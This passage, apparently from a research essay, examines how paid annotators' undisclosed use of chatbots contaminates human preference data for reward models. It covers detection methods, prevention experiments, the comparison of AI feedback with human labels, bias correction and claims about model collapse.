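The conference studies observed unpaid researchers, and the comparisons with expert annotators used classification tasks. None of them followed experts whom a company pays to train AI, so their rates and effects don't transfer directly to that work. Annotators paid per item have a stronger reason to hurry than peer reviewers, who save time by finishing quickly but don't earn more. But annotators choose the work, while ICML required some researchers to review because they had submitted papers, so its reviewers may have been more reluctant than paid experts.

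Peer reviews are also much longer than most justifications. The ICML reviews averaged around 3,500 characters, enough for both a general summary and one precise criticism. A two-sentence justification may contain only general praise, and it gives detectors less text to analyze.

An area chair reads the reasons behind a review score and can give less weight to a generous review that lacks specifics. A reward model trained on labels alone can't make that correction. A shifted judgment may therefore do more harm in preference data, where a consistent error can affect every answer the reward model scores, than in peer review, where a wrong score affects the decision on one paper. Generic text may do more direct harm in peer review, because authors and area chairs rely on it.

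## Detecting and discouraging undisclosed use

A reward model trained only on labels can't discount judgments that annotators delegated to a language model, so a project has to detect them before training or give annotators less reason to submit them. Companies can examine the wording of a justification, the annotator's activity on the page, or the answers themselves. Researchers have tested most of these checks on related tasks, such as surveys, summaries and essays, rather than on preference annotation.

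| Check | What it can observe | Catches a borrowed justification? | Catches a delegated judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Wording | Often, if the text is long enough | Only if the annotator also submits machine-written text |
| Paste and keystroke records | How text left and entered the page | Usually, if the annotator pasted it | Sometimes, because copying out both answers is a clue |
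| Completion time | Speed | Rarely | Sometimes, if the item took less time than reading it would |
| Screen monitoring | Programs open on that screen | Yes, if the chatbot is on that screen | Yes, if the chatbot is on that screen |
| Human reviewer | Wording, and whether the reasons fit the answers | Sometimes | Rarely, if the choice is plausible |
| Follow-up question | Whether the annotator can explain the choice | Rarely, if she made the choice herself | Often, in principle |
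| Task with a known answer | Whether the label is right | No | Only where models get the answer wrong |

### What a flag on a short note is worth

Suppose annotators submit 1,000 justifications and a language model wrote 30 percent of them. A classifier catches 80 percent of the machine-written notes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the human ones. It therefore makes 240 correct accusations and 35 false ones, and leaves 60 borrowed notes unflagged. If $\pi$ is the share of borrowed notes, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

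$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f},$$

which is 87 percent here. If annotators borrowed only 5 percent of the notes, the same classifier would make 40 correct accusations and about 48 false ones. Nobody knows the true rate in commercial preference annotation, so a company can't tell how far to trust a flag even if it knows its detector's error rates.

A detection rate of 80 percent is also optimistic for short text. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) tested three open detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). It set a separate cut-off for each length so that each detector would flag about 5 percent of human passages. The table applies the detection rates of the best detector, Binoculars, to the same 1,000 notes.

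| Length of each note | Detection rate | Correct flags | False flags | Borrowed notes missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 22% | 66 | 35 | 234 | 65% |
| 100 tokens | 29% | 87 | 35 | 213 | 71% |
| 200 tokens | 59% | 177 | 35 | 123 | 83% |

A two-sentence justification is often about 50 tokens long. Detectors of this type average per-token scores, and an average of few values varies more than an average of many, so the scores of human and machine passages overlap more when the passages are short. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found that other detectors also did worse when essays were cut from about 300 words to 50.

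A cut-off chosen for long documents can also produce many more false alarms on short ones. Suppose it flags a share $\alpha$ of human texts that are $n_0$ tokens long. If human texts have the same average score at every length, Janga and Zhan show that the share flagged at length $n$ is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent at 200 tokens becomes 12 percent at 50. In their tests, a Binoculars cut-off meant to flag 5 percent of human texts at 200 tokens flagged 17 percent at 50 tokens and 29 percent at 10. The other two detectors erred in the opposite direction, flagging fewer human texts and missing more machine-written ones, because their average score for human text changed with length.

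How often a detector mistakes human writing for machine writing also depends on the kind of writing. With one cut-off for all 50-token passages, one detector flagged 13.2 percent of human-written Wikipedia passages and 0.8 percent of human-written news passages. A project would need to set its cut-off using justifications it knows people wrote, perhaps by collecting some under supervision.

Combining many notes from the same annotator makes detection more reliable. Suppose a detector flags 22 percent of borrowed notes and 5 percent of honest ones. If its errors are independent, a company that acted on any single flag would accuse 92 percent of honest annotators within 50 notes. Requiring at least 7 flags in 50 notes would reduce that to about 1 percent and still catch about 94 percent of annotators who always borrow. But an honest annotator whose natural style resembles a chatbot's will be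 flagged repeatedly, and under this rule those errors will count as strong evidence against her. The rule will also usually miss someone who borrows one note in three.

Commercial detectors have done much better in tests. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram was the only tool they tested that could keep false positives at or below 0.5 percent without losing accuracy. Their test passages included reviews of 80 to 130 words and passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth. The Decoder reports that Pangram's error rates mostly stayed below 1 percent even on short texts, while GPTZero and Originality.ai struggled with very short ones. A detector with 1 percent errors in both directions would correctly flag 297 of the 1,000 notes and wrongly flag 7. But these tests compared human passages with entirely machine-written ones, and many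 real justifications may combine human and machine writing.

### Polished text and non-native writers

A detector can correctly identify a model's wording and still be wrong about whose reasons a text gives. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of human-written abstracts that a model had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. Neither flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The lawyer who finds the repeal and has a chatbot tidy her English could face the same accusation as someone who submits a generated paragraph.

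Some detectors offer a "mixed" verdict, which could help with edited text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both tools rarely labelled these essays "AI", but their false-positive rates were much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI use. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted its less confident verdicts.

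Projects recruit annotators from many countries, so detectors' errors on non-native English matter. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts an earlier test in which seven detectors misclassified more than half of the essays by non-native speakers but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, later reported that its own false-positive rates differed significantly between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words. Most annotators' justifications are shorter than that, so the difference could affect them.

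Newer results vary widely between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, comparing each original with a version corrected by a professional editor. Among originals from before ChatGPT, Binoculars flagged 0.0 percent as machine-written, Fast-DetectGPT 25 percent, RADAR 88 percent and a simple detector based on word ranks 100 percent. Human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate to 32 percent but lowered another detector's from 17 to 8 percent, so it can make a text look more or less machine-written depending on the detector.

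Park and colleagues had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so their study doesn't measure a gap between native and non-native writers. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents. Half of the originals were longer than 950 words. Janga and Zhan tested short passages but didn't study non-native writers, so neither study gives an error rate for a two-sentence note by someone writing in a second language.

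### Records of copying, timing and screens

Paste records can help detect undisclosed use without relying on writing style. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy, and recorded their typing, pasting and tab switching. In the conditions that allowed copying and pasting, 31 percent of respondents did at least one of the two, so a single paste was weak evidence of model use. The researchers flagged people who either copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, or pasted at least once for every open question.

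In the standard version of the survey, these rules and respondents' own admissions together flagged 8 percent of people on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk. These are rates of suspected use, because Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who used a model and derived the rules from the same responses. Survey respondents also have less at stake than paid annotators if a researcher rejects them.

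Annotators who borrow a justification from a chatbot usually paste it in as one large block. Those who delegate the judgment itself may paste nothing into the page, because they can copy both answers into a chatbot, read its verdict and click A. The only record is then of the copying, which can also have an innocent explanation, such as a lawyer copying the name of a statute to look it up. The order of events helps somewhat in telling delegation from borrowing. Copying both answers before choosing is consistent with delegation, while choosing first and pasting a paragraph afterwards suggests that the annotator borrowed only the justification.

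Tab switching was a poor clue. A rule based on frequent switches matched the results from the paste rules and admissions for 80 percent of the 199 respondents in this comparison. But the paste rules and admissions had identified only 46 of them, so a rule that flagged no one would have matched for 77 percent.

Studies conflict on whether people who use a language model finish faster. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that in the 720-worker Prolific experiment on summaries, people who admitted using a model spent 21.9 percent less time on the task. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected users were slower, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. About 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk, so the difference may partly reflect the platform. For preference labels, completion time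 is most informative when it is too short for the annotator to have read the answers. An annotator who chooses between two ten-page answers in a minute hasn't compared them properly, but she may have guessed instead of asking a chatbot. Someone who does ask a chatbot can also wait before submitting to avoid looking too fast.

Screen monitoring can provide direct evidence of both kinds of use. A reviewer whom New Scientist called Bob used it to find ChatGPT open in workers' tabs. Monitoring captures only the monitored screen, and random screenshots miss whatever happens between them. An open chatbot also doesn't show what the annotator used it for, since she may have been translating her notes. Xu and Malkin suggest locked browsers like those some universities use for exams. They also suggest compulsory screen recording, but only as a last resort because it invades privacy. They tested neither.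 A locked browser would suit questions of taste, but it would prevent a lawyer from checking whether a statute is in force.

Reviewers can recognise some machine-written text themselves. Two raters in Xu and Malkin's study mostly agreed about which respondents had used a model, and paste records or admissions supported 80 percent of their suspicions. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) reports that frequent users of ChatGPT for writing are good at detecting AI-generated text. Polished text is still a problem for such reviewers, and they can't tell from the label "A" alone whether a model chose it.

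### Questions and planted comparisons

A reviewer could ask the lawyer which sentence of answer A relies on the repealed statute, or where she confirmed the repeal. If she read the answers and made the choice herself, she can probably reply even if a chatbot wrote her paragraph. An annotator who let the chatbot choose would have to do the work now or consult it again. The check is therefore better at detecting chatbot-made choices than chatbot-written explanations, which is an advantage if labels matter most to the project. It works best in a live conversation soon after the task, but a poor answer still isn't proof, since many honest participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment gave reasons that didn't match their choices.

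Xu and Malkin tried open questions unrelated to the survey's subject. When they asked whom respondents would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 respondents. Such questions can identify someone who sends everything to a chatbot, but not someone who uses it only for difficult comparisons.

Tasks with known answers are a standard way to find careless workers. In the drone survey, 67 percent of suspected model users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91 percent of the other respondents. Xu and Malkin suspect that the first group used a model for the writing and clicked through the rest. Current chatbots answered the question easily, so an annotator who sent it to one would have passed.

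To catch delegated judgments, a project has to plant comparisons that models get wrong and competent people get right. Suppose models get 90 percent of the planted items wrong and honest experts get 20 percent wrong. If a company investigates anyone who gets at least six of ten planted items wrong, it will investigate nearly every annotator who always delegates and fewer than 1 in 100 honest experts. It will also miss about three quarters of the annotators who delegate one item in three. The contract comparison would work only while models overlook the repeal, so the company would have to keep replacing its items as models improve.

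Questions of taste provide no such items, and *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that comparison with an expert's choices also works poorly for them. A project could use the conditioned peer score instead.

### The Prolific prevention experiment

The same 720-worker experiment, from *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, is the most informative test of prevention. The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine combinations of request and abstract format. Workers got no request about AI, an indirect request to use their own words, or a direct request not to use language models. The abstract appeared as ordinary text or, to make copying harder, as an image or on a page with copying and pasting disabled. The table gives the share of summaries that a classifier estimated to be machine-written.

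| Request | Ordinary text | Text shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request and an image together reduced estimated use from 27.6 percent (95 percent interval 21.0 to 34.6) to 15.9 percent (11.9 to 20.3). These estimates are imprecise because each group had about 80 workers. Across the whole experiment, the indirect request lowered use by only 2 points, which could be chance. The image would be a weaker obstacle today because common chatbots can read images.

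One drawback of the direct request was the 5.8 percent fall in keyword retention mentioned earlier. The fall was similar among summaries that the classifier labelled as human-written. The researchers suspect that workers became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. A similar request might discourage annotators from quoting the answers they criticise, although a short quotation is often the most useful part of a justification.

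Asking workers not to use language models may also have made some hide their use. In the preprint of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a direct request reduced admitted use from 15.8 to 3.0 percent among workers who could still paste, but the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6 to 24.0 percent. Disabling pasting also removed one of the strict signs of model use, text pasted from ChatGPT's interface. In the group with a direct request and no pasting, 9.1 percent of workers admitted using ChatGPT, but no one showed any of the strict signs.

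Xu and Malkin got a worse result when they disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5 percent of respondents still used a model, and 29.4 percent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Another 13.7 percent of responses lacked keystroke data, which suggests that some people interfered with the recording. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving pasting enabled and keeping the records.

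When researchers asked 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use AI, the number of suspected AI users fell from four in the standard version to none, but the change was too small to rule out chance. A request had a clearer effect on browser agents, which are AI systems that operate web pages on their own and could complete a whole annotation, including the label. In February 2026, Google's Gemini agent refused every version of the survey. Claude completed some versions but refused all 30 times when the survey included a request not to use AI, while Perplexity's agent still completed 7 of 30. Agents that completed a survey nearly always disclosed that they were AI. A request and a question about AI use take little effort to add, though annotators could give an agent different instructions.

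### Changing the task

Both experiments tried to make model use harder or less acceptable without changing the task much. A project can also change which reasons it collects, when it collects them and what it pays for. Neither experiment tested these changes, so the case for them depends on how each would alter an annotator's work.

Making justifications optional removes the need to have a language model write one. Annotators with nothing specific to say can leave the box empty, and the remaining notes may be more informative. However, the project loses the extra effort that required justifications are meant to encourage, and reviewers have less to check. Optional notes also come disproportionately from people who like writing or have strong opinions, so they don't represent all annotators' reasons well. A compromise is to require justifications for a random tenth of items and tell annotators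 which ones only after they have made their choice.

Spoken justifications could help an Italian-speaking lawyer who knows the law but writes English slowly, especially if she can give them in Italian. Recordings also preserve hesitation and uncertainty that editing would remove. But annotators can read a generated paragraph aloud, and the project has to transcribe the recordings and protect them because voices could identify people.

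Asking annotators for evidence instead of prose makes authorship less important. A lawyer comparing two responses could highlight the passage in one that relies on a repealed statute and link to the official record of the repeal. A reviewer can check both in minutes. A model could supply the same evidence, so this doesn't prevent undisclosed use, but the evidence is useful whoever found it. The approach works poorly for judgments of tone or clarity, because a highlighted passage shows what the annotator reacted to but not why.

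An interface can easily lock the annotator's label before it opens the justification box, so that a generated paragraph can't lead the annotator to revise the stored label. This doesn't stop annotators from consulting a chatbot before choosing. Also hiding the request for a reason until after the choice would reduce the temptation to pick the answer that is easier to defend.

Permitting disclosed use gives annotators a reason to be honest about it. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend stating which uses are allowed, with examples, and recording the tool and the kind of help it gave. About half of the researchers who answered their question on acceptable use thought some assistance could be acceptable, most often for polishing language. A project could let annotators use a model for translation if they declare it, but forbid asking it which response to choose. Permission may increase total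 use, and some annotators will declare only a grammar check when they took the whole argument from a model. The buyer of the data can still train one reward model with the declared items and another without them, and see whether the scores change.

Paying annotators for their time instead of per item weakens the incentive to hurry, but it also rewards slowness, which pushes companies towards closer monitoring. The Prolific experiment paid £10 an hour and did not vary the rate, so it can't show whether better pay would have reduced model use.

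Companies could also pay annotators bonuses for quality. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares a fixed bonus for passing a quality threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. In its mathematical model, when a company already checks many items, doubling that number reduces its shortfall from an ideal contract by about half under steadily rising pay, but only by about a third under the fixed bonus. But if the company measures quality by consistency, either bonus would also reward people who copy a consistent chatbot.

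## Whether contamination undermines the human reference

No available check catches every borrowed justification or delegated judgment, so some of them remain in the data that developers use. The argument that this undermines the human reference has four premises:

1. Developers buy human preference data for information that language models lack.
2. Borrowed justifications and delegated judgments don't contain that information.
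3. Buyers can't reliably find and remove them.
4. Developers train reward models on the data that remains, and check reward models and AI judges against it.

If all four are true, developers partly train and check their models against other models while believing that they are using human judgment.

DSHR's Blog's *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026) quotes a 2023 article by Josh Dzieza in which a Kenyan annotator said he was having ChatGPT rate another chatbot's responses on seven criteria and was getting high marks for quality. Although this task involved ratings rather than comparisons, an annotator could delegate comparisons in the same way.

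Good evidence suggests that buyers can't reliably remove contaminated data from large datasets. According to the instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers on OpenAI projects must not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because the tools are unreliable. Tests of detectors on short text mostly justify that caution. But buyers can still get a small clean set, such as a thousand labels, by supervising the people who produce it, and that is enough for some purposes.

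The claim that contaminated items lack human information is only partly true, because an annotator can choose the label and borrow only the justification from a model. For standard reward models, the argument applies mainly to judgments that annotators delegated to a model and labels they changed after reading a model's opinion. How much is lost when annotators delegate a judgment depends on what people know that models don't, which is the most disputed part of the argument.

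### AI feedback as a substitute

Developers have openly trained on language models' judgments for years, with good results. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the practice began with a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a reward model on a language model's judgments of which answers were less harmful and people's judgments of which were more helpful. They didn't test whether the language model's labels were as good as human ones.

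In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared training on a model's preference labels with training on human ones. They gave a large model, PaLM 2 Large, pairs of answers and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. Models can favour an answer because of its position, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on the original human labels, and used each to train a small language model. They then had people evaluate the resulting language models.

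| Task | What people judged | Trained with AI labels | Trained with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | Response is harmless | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the two trained models directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful dialogue, so neither clearly won. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training on both kinds of label was no better than training on human labels alone.

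Models have also beaten people at other kinds of labelling. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Gilardi and colleagues titled *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*. Text annotation is related to preference labelling but isn't the same task, and crowd workers aren't the specialists companies now hire for legal or medical questions.

These results weaken the claim that developers need human labels for training, but they don't remove the need for a human reference. Human evaluators produced every figure in the table. The researchers also chose the wording of their PaLM 2 prompts by how well the resulting labels agreed with people's. If the evaluators had secretly used PaLM 2 to pick the better summary, the study would have shown only that PaLM 2 rates models trained on its own labels highly.

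The models in that experiment are now old, and the economic case for AI labels has become clearer since. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human and synthetic preference data under fixed annotation budgets. Synthetic data reached high win rates at a small fraction of the cost of human data, but the gains levelled off early. Human data matched or exceeded it on helpfulness only with more than ten times the budget, and didn't catch up on summarisation within the budgets tested. The researchers recommend starting with synthetic data and paying for human annotation where its higher ceiling justifies the cost. They generated the synthetic data with an 8-billion-parameter model, so it remains open whether a much stronger model would raise the ceiling for synthetic data.

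By 2026, it is hard to argue that developers need people for every preference label. The case for paying people rests on subjects where they notice what models miss, and on choices that only people can make for themselves. A contaminated batch is especially bad value in those cases, because the buyer pays the human price, perhaps more than ten times the synthetic one, for labels that are no more informative than synthetic labels.

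### What disclosure changes

A chatbot's label has the same effect on a reward model whether or not the developer knows where it came from, but a developer who knows can test the chatbot and correct for its biases. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which openly used a language model to label preferences, compared different judges, prompts and scoring methods before choosing a setup. An annotator who secretly pastes two answers into a chatbot probably hasn't made such comparisons, and the developer doesn't know which chatbot to test.

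*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats human and AI labels as two datasets, each with its own probabilities that a labeller prefers one answer to another. The AI labels are biased wherever these probabilities differ between the datasets. A developer with a small human dataset and a large AI dataset can estimate the difference and correct for it.

The simplest such correction is a subtraction. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer an answer with headings to the same answer without them. An AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and picks the answer with headings 70 percent of the time. People label a random 1,000 of these pairs and pick headings 50 percent of the time, while the judge picks headings for 70 percent of the same 1,000. The developer subtracts this 20-point difference from the judge's overall 70 percent and correctly estimates that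 people prefer headings half the time.

Now suppose that 35 percent of the "human" labels are copies of the judge's choices. People appear to pick headings in 0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 70 = 57 percent of pairs. The judge's bias looks like 13 points instead of 20, so the corrected estimate is 57 percent instead of 50. The share of the bias that survives the correction equals the share of labels that annotators copied. Adding more AI labels wouldn't reduce this error, because it comes from the human sample.

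More elaborate corrections can work well. In *DeDPO* (2026), a study of image-generation models, training on corrected synthetic labels matched or exceeded training on fully human-labelled data. This supports using AI labels openly, but the correction needs some labels that really come from people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but not very biased, and that synthetic data is the reverse. Contamination puts the bias of synthetic data into the one dataset that developers would use to measure that bias.

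### What the human reference is for

Whether a model's label can replace a person's also depends on why the developer asked a person. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, and delegating the label to a model does different damage in each.

Annotators can apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. For example, a company might write a policy on medical advice and ask annotators which answer follows it better. The designers' judgment is the standard here, so they can overrule an annotator they disagree with. An annotator who relies on a chatbot does little harm if the chatbot applies the policy well, and the designers can check the chatbot against some items they have labelled themselves.

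Annotators can also provide evidence. On a factual question, such as whether a statute is in force, the buyer wants knowledgeable sources, and a current model may be one. But if five annotators repeat the model's answer, they count as only one source. On what a community finds offensive, representative annotators provide evidence simply because they belong to that community. A chatbot can't replace them in the sample, even if it can predict their views, because it isn't a member of the community.

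In the third role, annotators have some authority to decide how a system should behave. Suppose a developer asks a representative group how blunt a chatbot should be with grieving users, and promises to follow the result. On Coyne's account, the group's authority comes from who the participants are, not from how accurate their answers are. If they let a chatbot vote for them, the result loses its authority even if the chatbot votes exactly as they would have. This is the strongest objection to delegation among those that don't depend on models being worse than people. But it applies to few commercial projects. Coyne thinks annotators have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public, and companies usually hire for skill, availability and price.

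Coyne also points out that agreement between annotators is the wrong test when the goal is to learn what a varied population prefers, since we should expect people to differ. Anyone who uses it anyway may mistake agreement caused by copying for a sign of quality.

### How firm the reference is without contamination

People's judgments of AI answers can be unstable even when no annotator uses a language model, so the human reference may not be a fixed standard. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers and sometimes saw an identical answer more than once. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100.

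One person in PRISM scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, someone rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded request for much the same thing at 0. For requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at 44 cases from PRISM in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, where the content gave the person nothing to have a preference about, and 14 as preferences the person had formed on the spot. Only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. Because this small set of cases was chosen for inconsistency, the proportions don't describe preference data in general.

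The result with the most serious consequences is the PluriHarms finding mentioned earlier, that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed 18.6 percent of majority verdicts on harm. The less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. (The abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but the results section describes the gap between the two halves.) Random inconsistency would make ratings noisier without lowering them.

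This is direct evidence about human feedback on AI, though rating one request is different from choosing between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences, and they leave open whether filtering leads to a better reward model. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some narrow majorities, so inconsistency may not explain all of the 18.6 percent.

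Wording can sway people as well. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models sound either authoritative or unsure. One group of crowd workers scored the quality of the answers and another marked their errors, while the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors when an answer was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in the unsure answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the unsure answers. Across all answers, assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68. This alone doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more confident.

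The workers scored individual answers, which is a closely related task. In the contract case, answer A gives the firm conclusion and cites the repealed statute, and a crowd worker could easily prefer it even without a chatbot's advice. A lawyer who checks the law is less likely to make this mistake, which is one reason to pay for experts.

Contamination still matters when the uncontaminated data is this poor, because human instability and copying from a model are separate problems, and fixing one can make the other worse. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving less weight to annotators who answer equivalent questions differently, but a consistency check like this can favour copiers. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators copy a chatbot that answers consistently, and the project removes the 30 least consistent people, none of whom copied. The remaining data looks better because it is more consistent,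 but the copiers' share has risen from 20 to 29 percent.

### Biases that need no cheating

A reward model can prefer answers that read like a chatbot's even if no annotator used a language model. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features common in chatbots' writing: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping everything else as similar as possible. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for example, helping to maintain healthy blood pressure became "hemodynamic homeostasis". People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair.

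The researchers compared these judgments with those of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of evaluations. On average, the five features correlated weakly and negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). The commercial models picked the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

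Part of the explanation may be that training magnifies small tendencies in the data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one of the two answers had a structure such as a list, that answer won 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4 percent of the time. A reward model can learn to use these features as shortcuts and rely on them more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the choices in this sample human, but the Skywork collection it comes from openly includes judgments by language models, so the imbalance isn't an exact measure of what people like.

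Headings are a poor sign of contamination for another reason. Of the five features, the reward models came closest to people on list formatting, with a conflict rate of about 15 percent. People often like tidy answers too. A developer who finds that a reward model overrates headings therefore can't infer that annotators delegated their judgments, and removing every delegated judgment might leave most of the problem in place. With added training examples in which the jargon-filled or flattering answer loses, the conflict rate fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, which is useful but leaves most of the conflict.

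### Checking a judge against its relatives

Bharadwaj and colleagues could measure how much the judges favored flattery because they had people's choices for comparison. If those people had asked a chatbot which answer was better, the gap between their choices and the judges' would have looked smaller. The check becomes circular when a model helps produce the human labels, because a similar model's apparent agreement with people is then partly agreement between models.

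The usual measure is simple. Lee and colleagues count how often an AI labeller's choice matches the human label and divide by the number of comparisons. Let $a$ be the judge's agreement with people who decide for themselves, and $m$ its agreement with the model that some annotators copy. If a share $c$ of the labels are copies, spread at random over the comparisons, the measured agreement is

$$(1-c)\,a + c\,m.$$

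The error is therefore $c(m-a)$. It is positive whenever the judge agrees with the copied model more than with people, which is probably the case if the judge is a newer version of that model.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two judges. The first is closely related to the chatbot that annotators use, and agrees with people 70 percent of the time and with the chatbot 90 percent of the time. The second comes from another company, and agrees with people 75 percent of the time and with the chatbot 70 percent of the time, so it is the better judge of what people prefer.

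| Share of labels copied from the chatbot | Measured score of the related judge | Measured score of the unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 75% |
| 10% | 72% | 74.5% |
| 20% | 74% | 74% |
| 30% | 76% | 73.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 72.5% |

Once annotators have copied more than a fifth of the labels, the developer will choose the worse judge. Collecting more labels of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the mistake. If the developer had trained the related judge on the same contaminated pool, that judge could agree with the chatbot even more often.

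Schroeder and colleagues observed this effect in a theme-labelling experiment, where GPT-4's labels scored far higher against people who had seen its suggestions than against people who worked alone. That was a related task, and the researchers openly showed the suggestions. The size of the effect in commercial preference data is unknown, because it depends on how many labels annotators copy and which model they use.

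Researchers often rely on a small human sample to validate a large amount of automated evaluation. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) is a typical case. It trained models with far fewer human labels than usual and relied mostly on an AI judge to score the results. It also included a small human evaluation to check that the scores didn't just reflect the judge's own preferences. The human evaluators and the AI judge agreed on the direction of all six comparisons. A full human evaluation would have taken about 20,000 judgments, which the method was meant to avoid. There is no sign that the evaluators used AI, and they worked during paid hours, so they had less reason to rush than someone paid per item. But their agreement with the AI judge is reassuring only if they formed their own judgments.

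The same dependence makes the problem fairly cheap to fix. With 1,000 comparisons labelled by people under supervision, the margin of error for a judge's agreement rate is about 3 percentage points. At the $30 per comparison assumed earlier for the lawyer, the labels would cost $30,000 plus the cost of supervision, a small fraction of the price of a typical data contract. A developer could keep this set out of training and use it to check models. The developer would have to replace it as questions and models change, and separate sets for law, medicine and other fields would cost more. Even so, the claim that contamination undermines the human reference is much weaker for a developer who maintains such a set than for one who draws training and test labels from the same unsupervised pool.

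### Whether this leads to model collapse

Journalists often connect annotators' use of AI with model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated text become worse and worse. Cox does this, as did the New Scientist article in which Alice, Bob and Carol described their work. The experiments behind the term used more extreme conditions than those found in contaminated preference data.

In the original experiments, published in 2024, researchers trained models on the output of earlier models, generation after generation. As quoted by DSHR's Blog, they found that "indiscriminate use of model-generated content" caused irreversible defects, and that the tails of the original distribution, meaning the rare cases, disappeared. Suppose a phrase appears in one human text in 1,000, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly generates 1,000 texts to train its successor. There is a 37 percent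 chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that case, the successor isn't trained on the phrase and can't pass it on. Over many generations, more and more rare material disappears this way.

Fresh human text interrupts the process because it can bring back lost phrases. In one of the original experiments with a small language model, keeping a random tenth of the human data in every generation left only minor degradation. According to HuffPost Greece, Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that collapse is a worst case that probably isn't happening in the real world, and that even 10 percent human data prevents it. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reports newer research suggesting that even tiny amounts may be enough. An earlier Scientific American article warned that even small quantities of AI-generated text would eventually poison a model.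 The later results make that warning look too strong for models that keep learning from some human text.

Preference labels also differ from training text because they mark one of two existing answers as better and give the reward model no text to imitate. If an annotator delegates that judgment to a language model, the resulting label can make the model being trained less likely to use a phrase, but it can't remove the phrase from that model's training text.

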